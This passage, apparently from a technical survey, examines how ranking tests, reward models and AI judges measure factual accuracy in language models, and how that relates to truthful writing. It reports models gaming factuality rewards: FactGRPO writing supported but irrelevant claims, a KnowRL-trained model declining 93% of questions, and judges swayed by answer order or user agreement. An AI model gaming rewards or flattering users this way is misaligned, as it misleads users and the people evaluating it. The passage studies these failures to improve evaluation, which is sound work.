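where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that source sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s_j$. The formula finds the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results. This has two weaknesses. A summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences may get little support from either one. Averaging can also hide an error. If three sentences score 0.99 and a fourth, unsupported one scores 0.30, the average is about 0.82, which beats a summary whose four sentences all score 0.80.

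The researchers first had crowdworkers label five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries. The table shows how often the top choice was incorrect for these articles, and how many top choices each ranker fixed or spoiled.

| Ranker | Top choice incorrect | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser's own order | 42.1% | – | – |
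| Random order | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

The researchers then applied ESIM to 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14.

ESIM's splits of 23 to 20 and 11 to 14 are both what we would expect from a ranker that made no difference, so chance could explain the reversal. On the new articles, ESIM also chose from 100 candidates instead of five, which gave incorrect summaries many more chances to get a high score by accident. BERT's split of 25 to 10 would arise only about 2% of the time if it had no effect, so its gain is probably real, but the researchers didn't have the BERT model available for the second trial.

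### ChatGPT on the same pairs

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, gave the 373 pairs to a version of GPT-3.5 and asked which summary was more consistent with the source. It chose correctly 85.2% of the time. The crowdworkers had reached 83.9%, a difference of about five pairs, so the two were roughly level. The best earlier system they list, an entailment model called DAE that checks grammatical relations one by one, had reached 83.6%.

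ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose, saying that both summaries were consistent or that neither was. Luo and colleagues counted these answers as failures, just as Falke and colleagues counted ties as errors. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they ordered the summaries. Their prompt template puts the correct one first, but a published example puts it second. If the correct summary usually came first, any tendency by ChatGPT to choose the first option would have raised its score.

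Seeing both claims seems to have helped. One article says that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, and a summary drops the words "half of". ChatGPT accepted this summary when shown it alone, but rejected it when shown a version that kept the words alongside it. When ChatGPT judged a set of whole summaries from the same collection one at a time, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 63.3%, or 74.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In five of the six collections Luo and colleagues tested, it recognised over 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. Comparing two claims largely cancels this tendency to accept claims.

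ChatGPT could also rate a summary on the wrong quality. The prompt for one rating task defined a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the article entails. ChatGPT gave one summary 1 out of 10 for leaving out details from the article, although all three human experts had given it full marks.

More recent prompts specify the steps for checking a claim. In *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) have a model split a claim into separate facts and check each in a fixed order. The model looks for the fact's subject and object in the document, checks how the document describes and relates them, and finally checks whether the document implies anything still unverified. For example, if a document says that ice can turn into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", the claim that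 vapour can turn into ice passes the last check even though the document doesn't state it. The method used over 80% fewer tokens than unguided reasoning, and its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that need more computation. It also gives a direct true-or-false verdict, whereas an entailment score needs a cut-off that may have to change from one dataset to the next.

### One accurate answer among four

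Reward models have to score whole answers, which can run to several paragraphs and contain a single error. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing picks the accurate one 25% of the time. One inaccurate answer to a question about cricket describes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

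The answers come from nine language models. Some errors occurred naturally, and others came from researchers telling the model to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed.

The test supplies no source document, so it counts an answer as "accurate" if two AI judges endorsed it. The researchers spot-checked some of the results. If both judges accepted the same false claim, the label would be wrong, and there would be no disagreement to reveal the error.

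| System | Type | Accuracy on factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | AI judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained by the researchers | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 67.4% |

These systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger general models have appeared since. Under the normal model used earlier to compare tests, 87.2% accuracy with four options corresponds to about 95% with two, and 67.4% to about 84%. By that rough measure, the weakest system in the table did about as well as ChatGPT on the summary pairs, although the two tests are otherwise very different.

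Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.3% is surprising because the researchers had kept only items on which it picked the answer labelled accurate. If the scored test had made the same request, it should have scored close to 100%. But that test asked judges to pick the best answer or to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers reported whichever method worked better for each judge. Judges that rated answers often gave several the same rating, which earned only partial credit. So a judge can identify the most accurate answer when asked for it, yet choose another when asked for the best or give both the same rating. Random variation between runs may also explain some of the gap.

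Malik and colleagues found the subset hardest when all the inaccurate answers contained natural errors, which suggests that reward models are better at noticing errors that a model planted. They don't publish the size of the difference. There weren't enough natural errors to fill the test, so a little over half of it uses planted ones, and the accuracies in the table are probably higher than they would be on natural errors alone. The rule-made errors in the tests on summaries had the same weakness.

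A reward model's accuracy on factuality also depends on the preferences it learnt from. The researchers trained reward models from five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two preference datasets, Tülu and Skywork. The Focus subset tests whether a reward model prefers an answer that stays on topic.

| Training preferences | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 69.1–75.4% | 71.3–76.2% |
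| Skywork | 60.2–63.2% | 83.4–93.7% |

For all five models, Skywork's preferences gave better results than Tülu's on Focus and worse results on factuality. A developer who looked only at an average over many skills could therefore choose a reward model that is relatively poor at penalising false statements. Tülu's advantage on factuality may also come from its size (270,000 comparisons to Skywork's 80,000) or from its use of GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers. GPT-4o also labelled the factuality answers, so a reward model trained on Tülu may have learnt some of GPT-4o's mistakes along with its knowledge.

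### When the judge must be right in both orders

A judge that sees two answers may favour one because of its position. *JudgeBench* (2024) therefore presents each pair of answers in both orders. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response to a question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing on the 350 pairs, and reward models were right 59% to 64% of the time. *JudgeBench* notes that reward models score each response separately, so order can't explain their errors.

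Unlike JudgeBench, ContextualJudgeBench supplies a document that settles the answer to each question. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built it from 2,000 pairs of responses. Some pairs set a response that is faithful to the document against an unfaithful one. Others test whether the judge prefers a response that is more complete, more concise, or right to refuse to answer. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% "consistent accuracy", which requires the judge to choose correctly whichever response comes first.

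It would be a mistake to compare that 55% with a chance level of 50%. As with both-correct accuracy, a judge that guesses afresh each time scores only 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. Only a judge with a stable preference unrelated to the right answer would get about 50%. If $a$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $f$ the share on which its choice changes with the order, its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is

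$$a + \frac{f}{2}.$$

If the consistent accuracy $a$ is 0.55, the ordinary accuracy could be anywhere from 55%, if the judge never changes its choice when the responses are swapped, to 77.5%, if it changes its choice on all the remaining pairs. At the low end, the judge consistently prefers the wrong response in 45% of pairs, while at the high end it is never consistently wrong but depends heavily on order. These problems call for different remedies, so a tester should report the share of changed choices alongside the consistent accuracy.

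The 55% also covers every kind of pair, so it doesn't show how well o1 told faithful responses from unfaithful ones. Tests of legal answers have a similar problem. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) presents 1,220 pairs, compares the two answers in each on a list of qualities ordered by importance, and classifies the pair by the first quality on which they differ. That quality is whether to refuse in 957 pairs and faithfulness in 169. Only 12 of the 156 test pairs are classified under faithfulness, so a reward model could do well on this test by learning when to refuse. With only 12 pairs, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

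### How order changes a choice

Suppose a judge's log-odds for choosing the supported claim are $g$ apart from any effect of order, and that the first position adds $b$ to the log-odds of whichever claim occupies it. The judge's log-odds for the supported claim are then

$$g + b \ \text{ when it comes first}, \qquad g - b \ \text{ when it comes second}.$$

A judge that always names the more probable option is right in both orders only when $g$ is larger than $|b|$. For example, a judge with $b = 1$ has log-odds of 4 and 2 on a pair with $g = 3$, so it picks the supported claim in both orders. On a pair with $g = 0.5$, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so it picks whichever claim comes first. Averaging the two log-odds gives $g$ in both cases, so a tester who has the judge's probabilities can remove the bias without discarding the pair.

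The same bias can therefore look large or small, depending on how closely matched each pair is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures consistency on 29 pairs of good answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which two judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The paper describes this as a stress test and notes that judges may be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. Pairs of claims that differ by a word or two may be closer to the stress test than to everyday use, because they are matched to remove every other reason to prefer one claim.

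A badly arranged test can also make a judge look biased. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how judges react to reworded prompts, reports such a fault in a benchmark. The benchmark rotated through its prompt templates in step with its alternation of correct and incorrect answers, so the pair of templates revealed the right answer. Two of the templates had a 75/25 split between labels, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to strongly prefer some templates over others. The benchmark also reused responses with contradictory labels, which would have marked a perfectly consistent judge wrong on nearly half of the preference items. *JudgeSense* recommends publishing the score of a system that ignores the content, much like the claim-only baselines in earlier sections.

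Refusals can also distort the results. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another given the same prompts declined none. Judges are more likely to decline sensitive material, so leaving out refused items can bias the measured accuracy. If a judge answers 75% of the pairs and gets 80% of those right, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 60%, if it would have got all the refused pairs wrong, to 85%, if it would have got them all right.

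### Length, style and agreement

A reward model can learn its raters' preference for length, formatting or a confident tone. If accurate answers in the training data also tend to be longer, a reward model can score well by rewarding length. RM-Bench tests for this by taking prompts from the original RewardBench and varying the style and length of the responses. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on both tests. Excluding the three weakest, the other 14 scored between 76.2% and 89.3% on RewardBench but between 65.9% and 71.2% on RM-Bench. Each lost at least 10 points, and some lost 21.

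Style probably accounts for part of this drop, but RM-Bench's errors may also be harder to detect. To isolate style, a tester would write each claim in plain and polished versions and compare all four combinations. If the reward model picks the supported claim when both are plain, but the unsupported claim when only that claim is polished, style has outweighed support.

A reward model can also favour an answer that agrees with the user. It could learn this from raters who preferred answers that confirmed their own mistaken views. The test is another crossed design, with the user's opinion in place of the second piece of evidence. The evidence is "The bridge opened in 1932", and the reward model scores the answers "1932" and "1959" after two prompts. In one the user says they believe the bridge opened in 1932, and in the other they say 1959. If the lead of "1932" is $L_1$ after the first prompt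 and $L_2$ after the second, then

$$\text{lead without the opinion} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of agreement} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2},$$

provided that the two opinions have equally strong effects. With invented leads of 3 and −1, the supported answer has an underlying lead of 1, but agreement is worth 2, so a user who is wrong receives the wrong answer. Testing only with users who are right would give a ranking accuracy of 100% on this pair and conceal the problem.

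### Judges and their own family

Reward models start out as language models, and they slightly prefer text from the model they started from. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Because the responses differed in quality, the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same ones. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's output higher than the other reward models did, and this held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. This is another reason to take the claims in a ranking test from several models.

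In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, the results depended heavily on the judge. The study measures how often models add claims of their own when the supplied text only partly covers a question. Replacing the judge, a Claude Haiku model, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in Llama's. Since both rates rose, most of the change seems to come from leniency in the weaker judge. The larger rise for Haiku's answers could mean that the Haiku judge had been more lenient toward its own writing, but the two models write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

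Changing the judge also changed the study's conclusion. With the first judge, the interval for the difference between the two models barely excluded zero. With the second, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. The tester would need human labels to decide which result to trust, because a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Does training on truth produce a political lean?

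Developers could try to avoid the biases in human preferences by training a reward model only on true and false statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way and then measured how they scored political opinions.

The researchers took true and false statements from four sources: FEVER, TruthfulQA, the science question dataset SciQ, and 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In each training comparison, the true statement was the preferred response. They trained reward models from Pythia language models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). For each of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, they repeated the training on five different splits of the data. For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning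 statements on the same topic, with instructions to keep the length and style similar.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average reward, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured the left-leaning statements. The 12 results aren't independent, because they share three language models and one set of political statements. If the left-leaning statements had some advantage unrelated to politics, it would affect all 12 results.

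The political lean varied by topic. In a regression on the truth-trained models' rewards, the effect of a statement being right-leaning was −0.050 overall, with an adjustment for each topic. The combined effect was about −0.23 for labour unions, favouring the left, but about +0.15 for the death penalty and +0.03 for taxation, favouring the right. A simple rule that left-leaning statements are true doesn't fit this pattern.

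Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the reward models' left lean. The first is that the truthfulness data contained political material. They found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, but the lean appeared even though they had removed this material before training. The second is that true statements and left-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as how often they use "not". To test this, they trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. When they trained it on the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, its scores showed a political pattern similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its pattern had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

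Differences between the datasets also count against negation as the main cause. In FEVER, negated claims are mostly false, whereas in TruthfulQA, true answers are more likely to open with a negation. If a reward model learnt only this cue, the two datasets would push it in opposite directions. Yet at most one of the 12 combinations did not lean left, so at least two of the three model sizes must have leaned left on each dataset.

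Several explanations remain. The Pythia models may have learnt from their training text to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions, and training on truth may have brought this out. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have learnt subtler quirks of the datasets. Some left-leaning statements may also make better-supported factual claims than the right-leaning statements paired with them, for instance on climate change. Many pairs combine a value with a prediction, such as whether clean energy will create jobs, so a reward model could respond to either.

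The experiment also lacks a comparison that isolates the effect of truth, because the existing reward models differ from the Pythia ones in size, starting model and training method. A tester could train the same Pythia models on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, and on preferences for something unrelated to truth, such as brevity. If those reward models also leaned left, the cause would lie in the starting models or the political statements. To check whether factual content matters, the tester could also separate the political pairs that make checkable claims from those that express only values, and score the checkable ones with evidence in the prompt.

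## Does ranking claims well go with writing truthfully?

A ranking test gives the model both claims, but a model that writes has to find the right one among all the sentences it could produce. Suppose we ask a model when the bridge was widened, without showing it the evidence, and it assigns these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1959 (supported) | 0.10 |
| 1932 (the unsupported claim in the test) | 0.02 |
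| 1958 | 0.25 |
| All other wrong years together | 0.63 |

The model ranks the test pair correctly, since 1959 is five times as probable as 1932. But if it samples its answers from these probabilities, it will write the right year only 10% of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will write 1958 every time. The two claims in the test account for only 12% of the probability, and the ranking doesn't depend on how the other 88% is distributed.

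Adding more false alternatives doesn't fully solve this, because the right birthday can outrank all 364 wrong ones with a probability only just above 1/365, or 0.27%. In Muhlgay and colleagues' annotated continuations, real models often wrote something false about a fact they had ranked correctly.

A model can also fail the ranking test and still write few falsehoods. If it answers "I don't know" with probability 0.95, "1932" with 0.04 and "1959" with 0.01, it ranks the pair wrongly but states a wrong year only 4% of the time.

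### A bound that connects judging and writing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a model whose probabilities separate valid texts from errors badly must also write errors. They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Half the items in their imagined test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, all equally likely. The model "accepts" a text if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it writes an error, then

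$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term measures calibration. If $A$ is the set of accepted texts, $\delta$ is the difference between the model's probability of writing a text in $A$ and $A$'s share of the training data.

The proof is short. The model can go wrong by rejecting a valid text or accepting an error, and each kind of item is half the test. With $p(A)$ for the share of training data in $A$,

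$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = [1 - p(A)] + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most the model's probability of writing an accepted error. The first term is at most the model's probability of writing a rejected text, plus $\delta$. Each valid rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together these texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$. The accepted and rejected errors together contribute $\text{err}$, the model's total probability of writing an error.

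For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 20% of the test items and $\delta$ is 0.03, its written answers must be wrong at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.03, or about 36%, of the time. The factor of 2 puts the two error rates on a similar scale, because guessing gets half the test items wrong, whereas a model can be wrong nearly every time it writes. It doesn't mean that writing is twice as hard as judging.

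We can extend the argument to ranking. Draw one valid text and one error in the same way as for the test. If the model accepts the first and rejects the second, the valid text must have the higher probability. A ranking error therefore requires at least one misclassification, and the ranking error rate $R$ can't exceed $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. This gives

$$\text{err} \ge R - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

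When the last two terms are small, a model that misranks 30% of these pairs must write errors at least about 30% of the time. A perfect ranking score doesn't guarantee truthful writing, because the lower bound on the error rate is then zero or below.

The bound also has several conditions:

- The training data must contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which does contain them, to produce more errors in the model's writing.
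- The model must be reasonably well calibrated. Pretraining encourages this, because if $\delta$ were large, training could improve the model's predictions just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down. Later training can undo it. A model that always answers "I don't know" writes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large enough to cancel the bound.
- There must be many more errors than valid texts. A true-or-false question has one of each, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.
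- The errors in the test must be a random sample of all plausible errors. Testers usually choose near-misses, so they can't insert an accuracy from FACTOR, for example, into the formula.

We therefore learn more from the theorem about base models than about chatbots. It also counts a biography with one false sentence as an error, just like a biography with ten, and it doesn't define truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. The 2025 theorem holds for any division of texts into valid ones and errors, as long as the training data contains only valid texts. We could therefore define an error as a claim that the evidence in the prompt doesn't support.

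Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out missing dates from the ones it has seen. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data alone. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Do models judge better than they write?

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, compared the two abilities directly. They had four models complete sentences from the first two tokens of FEVER claims and write five-sentence paragraphs about subjects from Wikipedia, with 50 outputs per model for each task. Three workers checked each sentence against Wikipedia. The researchers also had some of the models judge existing claims, with and without ten retrieved passages. These are the results for the weakest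 and strongest writers:

| | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sentences that were true | 33.3% | 89.8% |
| True sentences within paragraphs | 10.2% | 37.4% |
| Paragraphs with every sentence true | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct verdicts on FEVER, with passages | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Correct verdicts on FEVER, without passages | 74.4% | 73.8% |

FLAN-T5 wrote far more falsehoods than GPT-3.5 but was slightly better at judging claims. It also judged claims better on two other sets from Wikipedia when both models had the passages. So a tester who chose between the two by how well they judged claims would have picked FLAN-T5.

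The comparison is less convincing as evidence that judging is easier than writing, because the models had passages to read only when they judged. Without the passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy on one of the other sets, BoolQ-FV, fell from 85.5% to 56.0%, well below the 70.6% it would have scored by always answering "true". Much of its success as a judge must therefore have come from reading the passages.

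Without passages, GPT-3.5 even did better at completing sentences (89.8%) than at judging claims (73.8%). One likely reason is that after the words "Swedish Empire", a model can state any fact it has learned about the empire, but when judging, it has to assess whichever claim the tester picked. We also can't treat the gap between the two percentages as a difference in ability, because guessing gets about half of the verdicts right and writing has no comparable chance level.

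GPT-3.5's true sentences tended to fall in the same paragraphs, a pattern that pairs of claims don't reveal. If each sentence had an independent 37.4% chance of being true, a paragraph of average length (4.3 sentences) would be entirely true only about 1.5% of the time. In fact, five of the 22 paragraphs (22.7%) were entirely true. GPT-3.5 probably had a lot of information about some of the subjects and very little about others.

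More recent models also make errors that they can partly detect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model wrote two independent answers to each question and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent. This reduced the number of errors in all four models, but also the number of correct answers.

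In another version, each model was told always to give its best guess, and it chose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy for all four models. This version is closer to a ranking test, and the result suggests each model could rank its own answers better than chance. Neither check catches a mistake that the model makes both times.

### Choosing among drafts

The best-of-two experiment also shows how good ranking can improve writing without any further training. Suppose a model writes two answers to each question, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the questions. If the ranker picks the right one with probability $a$ in those cases, accuracy rises by

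$$\text{gain} = d\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $d$ = 0.2 and $a$ = 0.8, the gain is 6 percentage points. Even a perfect ranker would gain only 10 points, because ranking helps only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. A poor ranker gains nothing, which fits Falke and colleagues' second trial, where reranking summaries brought no improvement.

Menick and colleagues used selection on a larger scale in GopherCite, which answers questions with quotations from web pages. A reward model picks the system's answers, and they trained it on human comparisons and on comparisons made from FEVER claims. Raters found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined the third of the questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

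But some of GopherCite's supported answers to questions about common misconceptions were false. In a ranking test the tester fixes the evidence, whereas GopherCite chose both the claim and the quotation. It could therefore get a high reward for a false claim by quoting a page that supported it, and the researchers hadn't tried to filter out unreliable pages. Even a reward model that ranked every claim correctly against its quotation would have this problem.

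### Training on the score

Developers can also use comparisons to change the model itself, as in DPO. This doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer the more probable one, because DPO looks at how far each answer's probability has moved from its starting point. Here are invented log-probabilities for one pair:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | −20 | −22 | −2 |
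| Unsupported answer | −15 | −19 | −4 |

The supported answer has gained 2 relative to the unsupported one, which counts as progress in DPO. But the unsupported answer is still more probable, so a ranking test would mark the pair wrong. The title of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) refers to this kind of failure. Both answers have also become less probable, so the model is now more likely to write something else, and the comparison doesn't control whether that is true.

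*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five published methods for training models to be more factual, applying each to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. VeriScore, an automatic checker, scored the model's biographies by extracting their claims and comparing each with web search results. GPT-4o graded the model's written answers to TruthfulQA.

| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Average share supported | TruthfulQA accuracy |
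|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because it makes hardly any claims. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They were already that short after an earlier training stage on brief answers to quiz-style questions, so the reward may not have made them short, but it didn't lengthen them either.

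FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in a response and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. The formula does not measure whether a claim answers the question. In one case, when prompted for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 out of a possible 1. The full reward has a term for relevance, but it adds at most 0.1.

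Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the reward, and they report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain supported but irrelevant claims. Their other figures make it doubtful that the reward caused this. For each method that wrote full biographies, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained such claims, so FactGRPO is at the low end. On more general questions, 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 20% for the untrained model, which is at most weak evidence of an effect.

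KnowRL illustrates a different problem. Its reward for correctness is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is above two-thirds. Several of the researchers' training runs ended with the model declining almost every question. The original developers' own trained model declined 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the measure leaves out declined questions, while its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

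The researchers then scored each method's writing with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's writing than for FLAME's own, while the KnowRL and FAITH rewards were higher for FLAME's writing. If all the rewards measured factuality, they should have roughly agreed.

These results don't rule out that this kind of training can work. Amatya and colleagues used one small model, trained each method once, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. They also found one clear success, in which FactAlign's original trained model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones on 190 prompts than the model it was trained from.

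### Right by luck

Grading only whether an answer is correct also rewards guesses. *Why Didn't It Check?* gave a version of Qwen3 a table with one relevant value missing, which the model could look up with a single tool call. The instructions forbade guessing. In 64 such cases, the model gave 54 correct answers, of which 43 had the support they needed and 11 were lucky. The other ten answers were unsupported and wrong.

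An automatic rule identified all 21 unsupported answers without knowing the correct ones. It tried every permitted value for the missing information, and if the correct answer changed with the value, the model lacked enough evidence to answer. When the rule triggered a lookup, the model corrected its ten wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been correct by luck, which now had support.

A larger experiment with the same model produced 33 unsupported answers in 512 attempts. In replays of those cases, the model withdrew all 33 answers when the missing value contradicted them and kept all 33 when the value supported them. It changed none of them after a reply of the same length that contained no information. The model could use the evidence but had failed to look for it. A ranking test with the missing value in the prompt would probably not have detected this problem, because the model would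 not have needed to look up the value. A version of Gemma 4, however, looked up the value in all 512 of its attempts.

### When is a ranking test enough?

The case for ranking tests is mostly practical. They need few resources, the labels are fixed in advance, and every model is tested on the same claims. Judging generated text adds several sources of error. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for the methods that produced long text. Where two people checking a sample of VeriScore's verdicts agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A model can also improve its score on generated text by writing less or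 keeping to easy facts.

But users read generated text, and a ranking test leaves out much of what determines whether that text is true, including which facts the model states, whether it declines to answer and whether it looks for evidence. There is also no good evidence that ranking accuracy predicts truthful writing across models. Muhlgay and colleagues compared two models, which is too few to settle the question, and in Guan and colleagues' study the model that was better at judging claims wrote less truthfully. A convincing study would compare many models of similar size and general ability, using the same facts and providing the same evidence in both tasks.

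Until someone does that, a ranking test is most useful for comparing versions of one model during development, when a sudden drop in accuracy is a reason to investigate. A decision to release a model should be based on what it writes, including how often it declines to answer.

Ranking can also help explain a written error. If a model writes that the bridge opened in 1959, the tester can correct the year to 1932 and ask the model which version the evidence supports, presenting the two versions in both orders. If the model reliably picks 1932, having it check its own draft might have caught the mistake. If it picks 1959, it has probably misread the evidence, and using the same model to choose among more drafts is unlikely to help. The tester should ask the model to choose instead of comparing the likelihoods of the two versions, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own wording.
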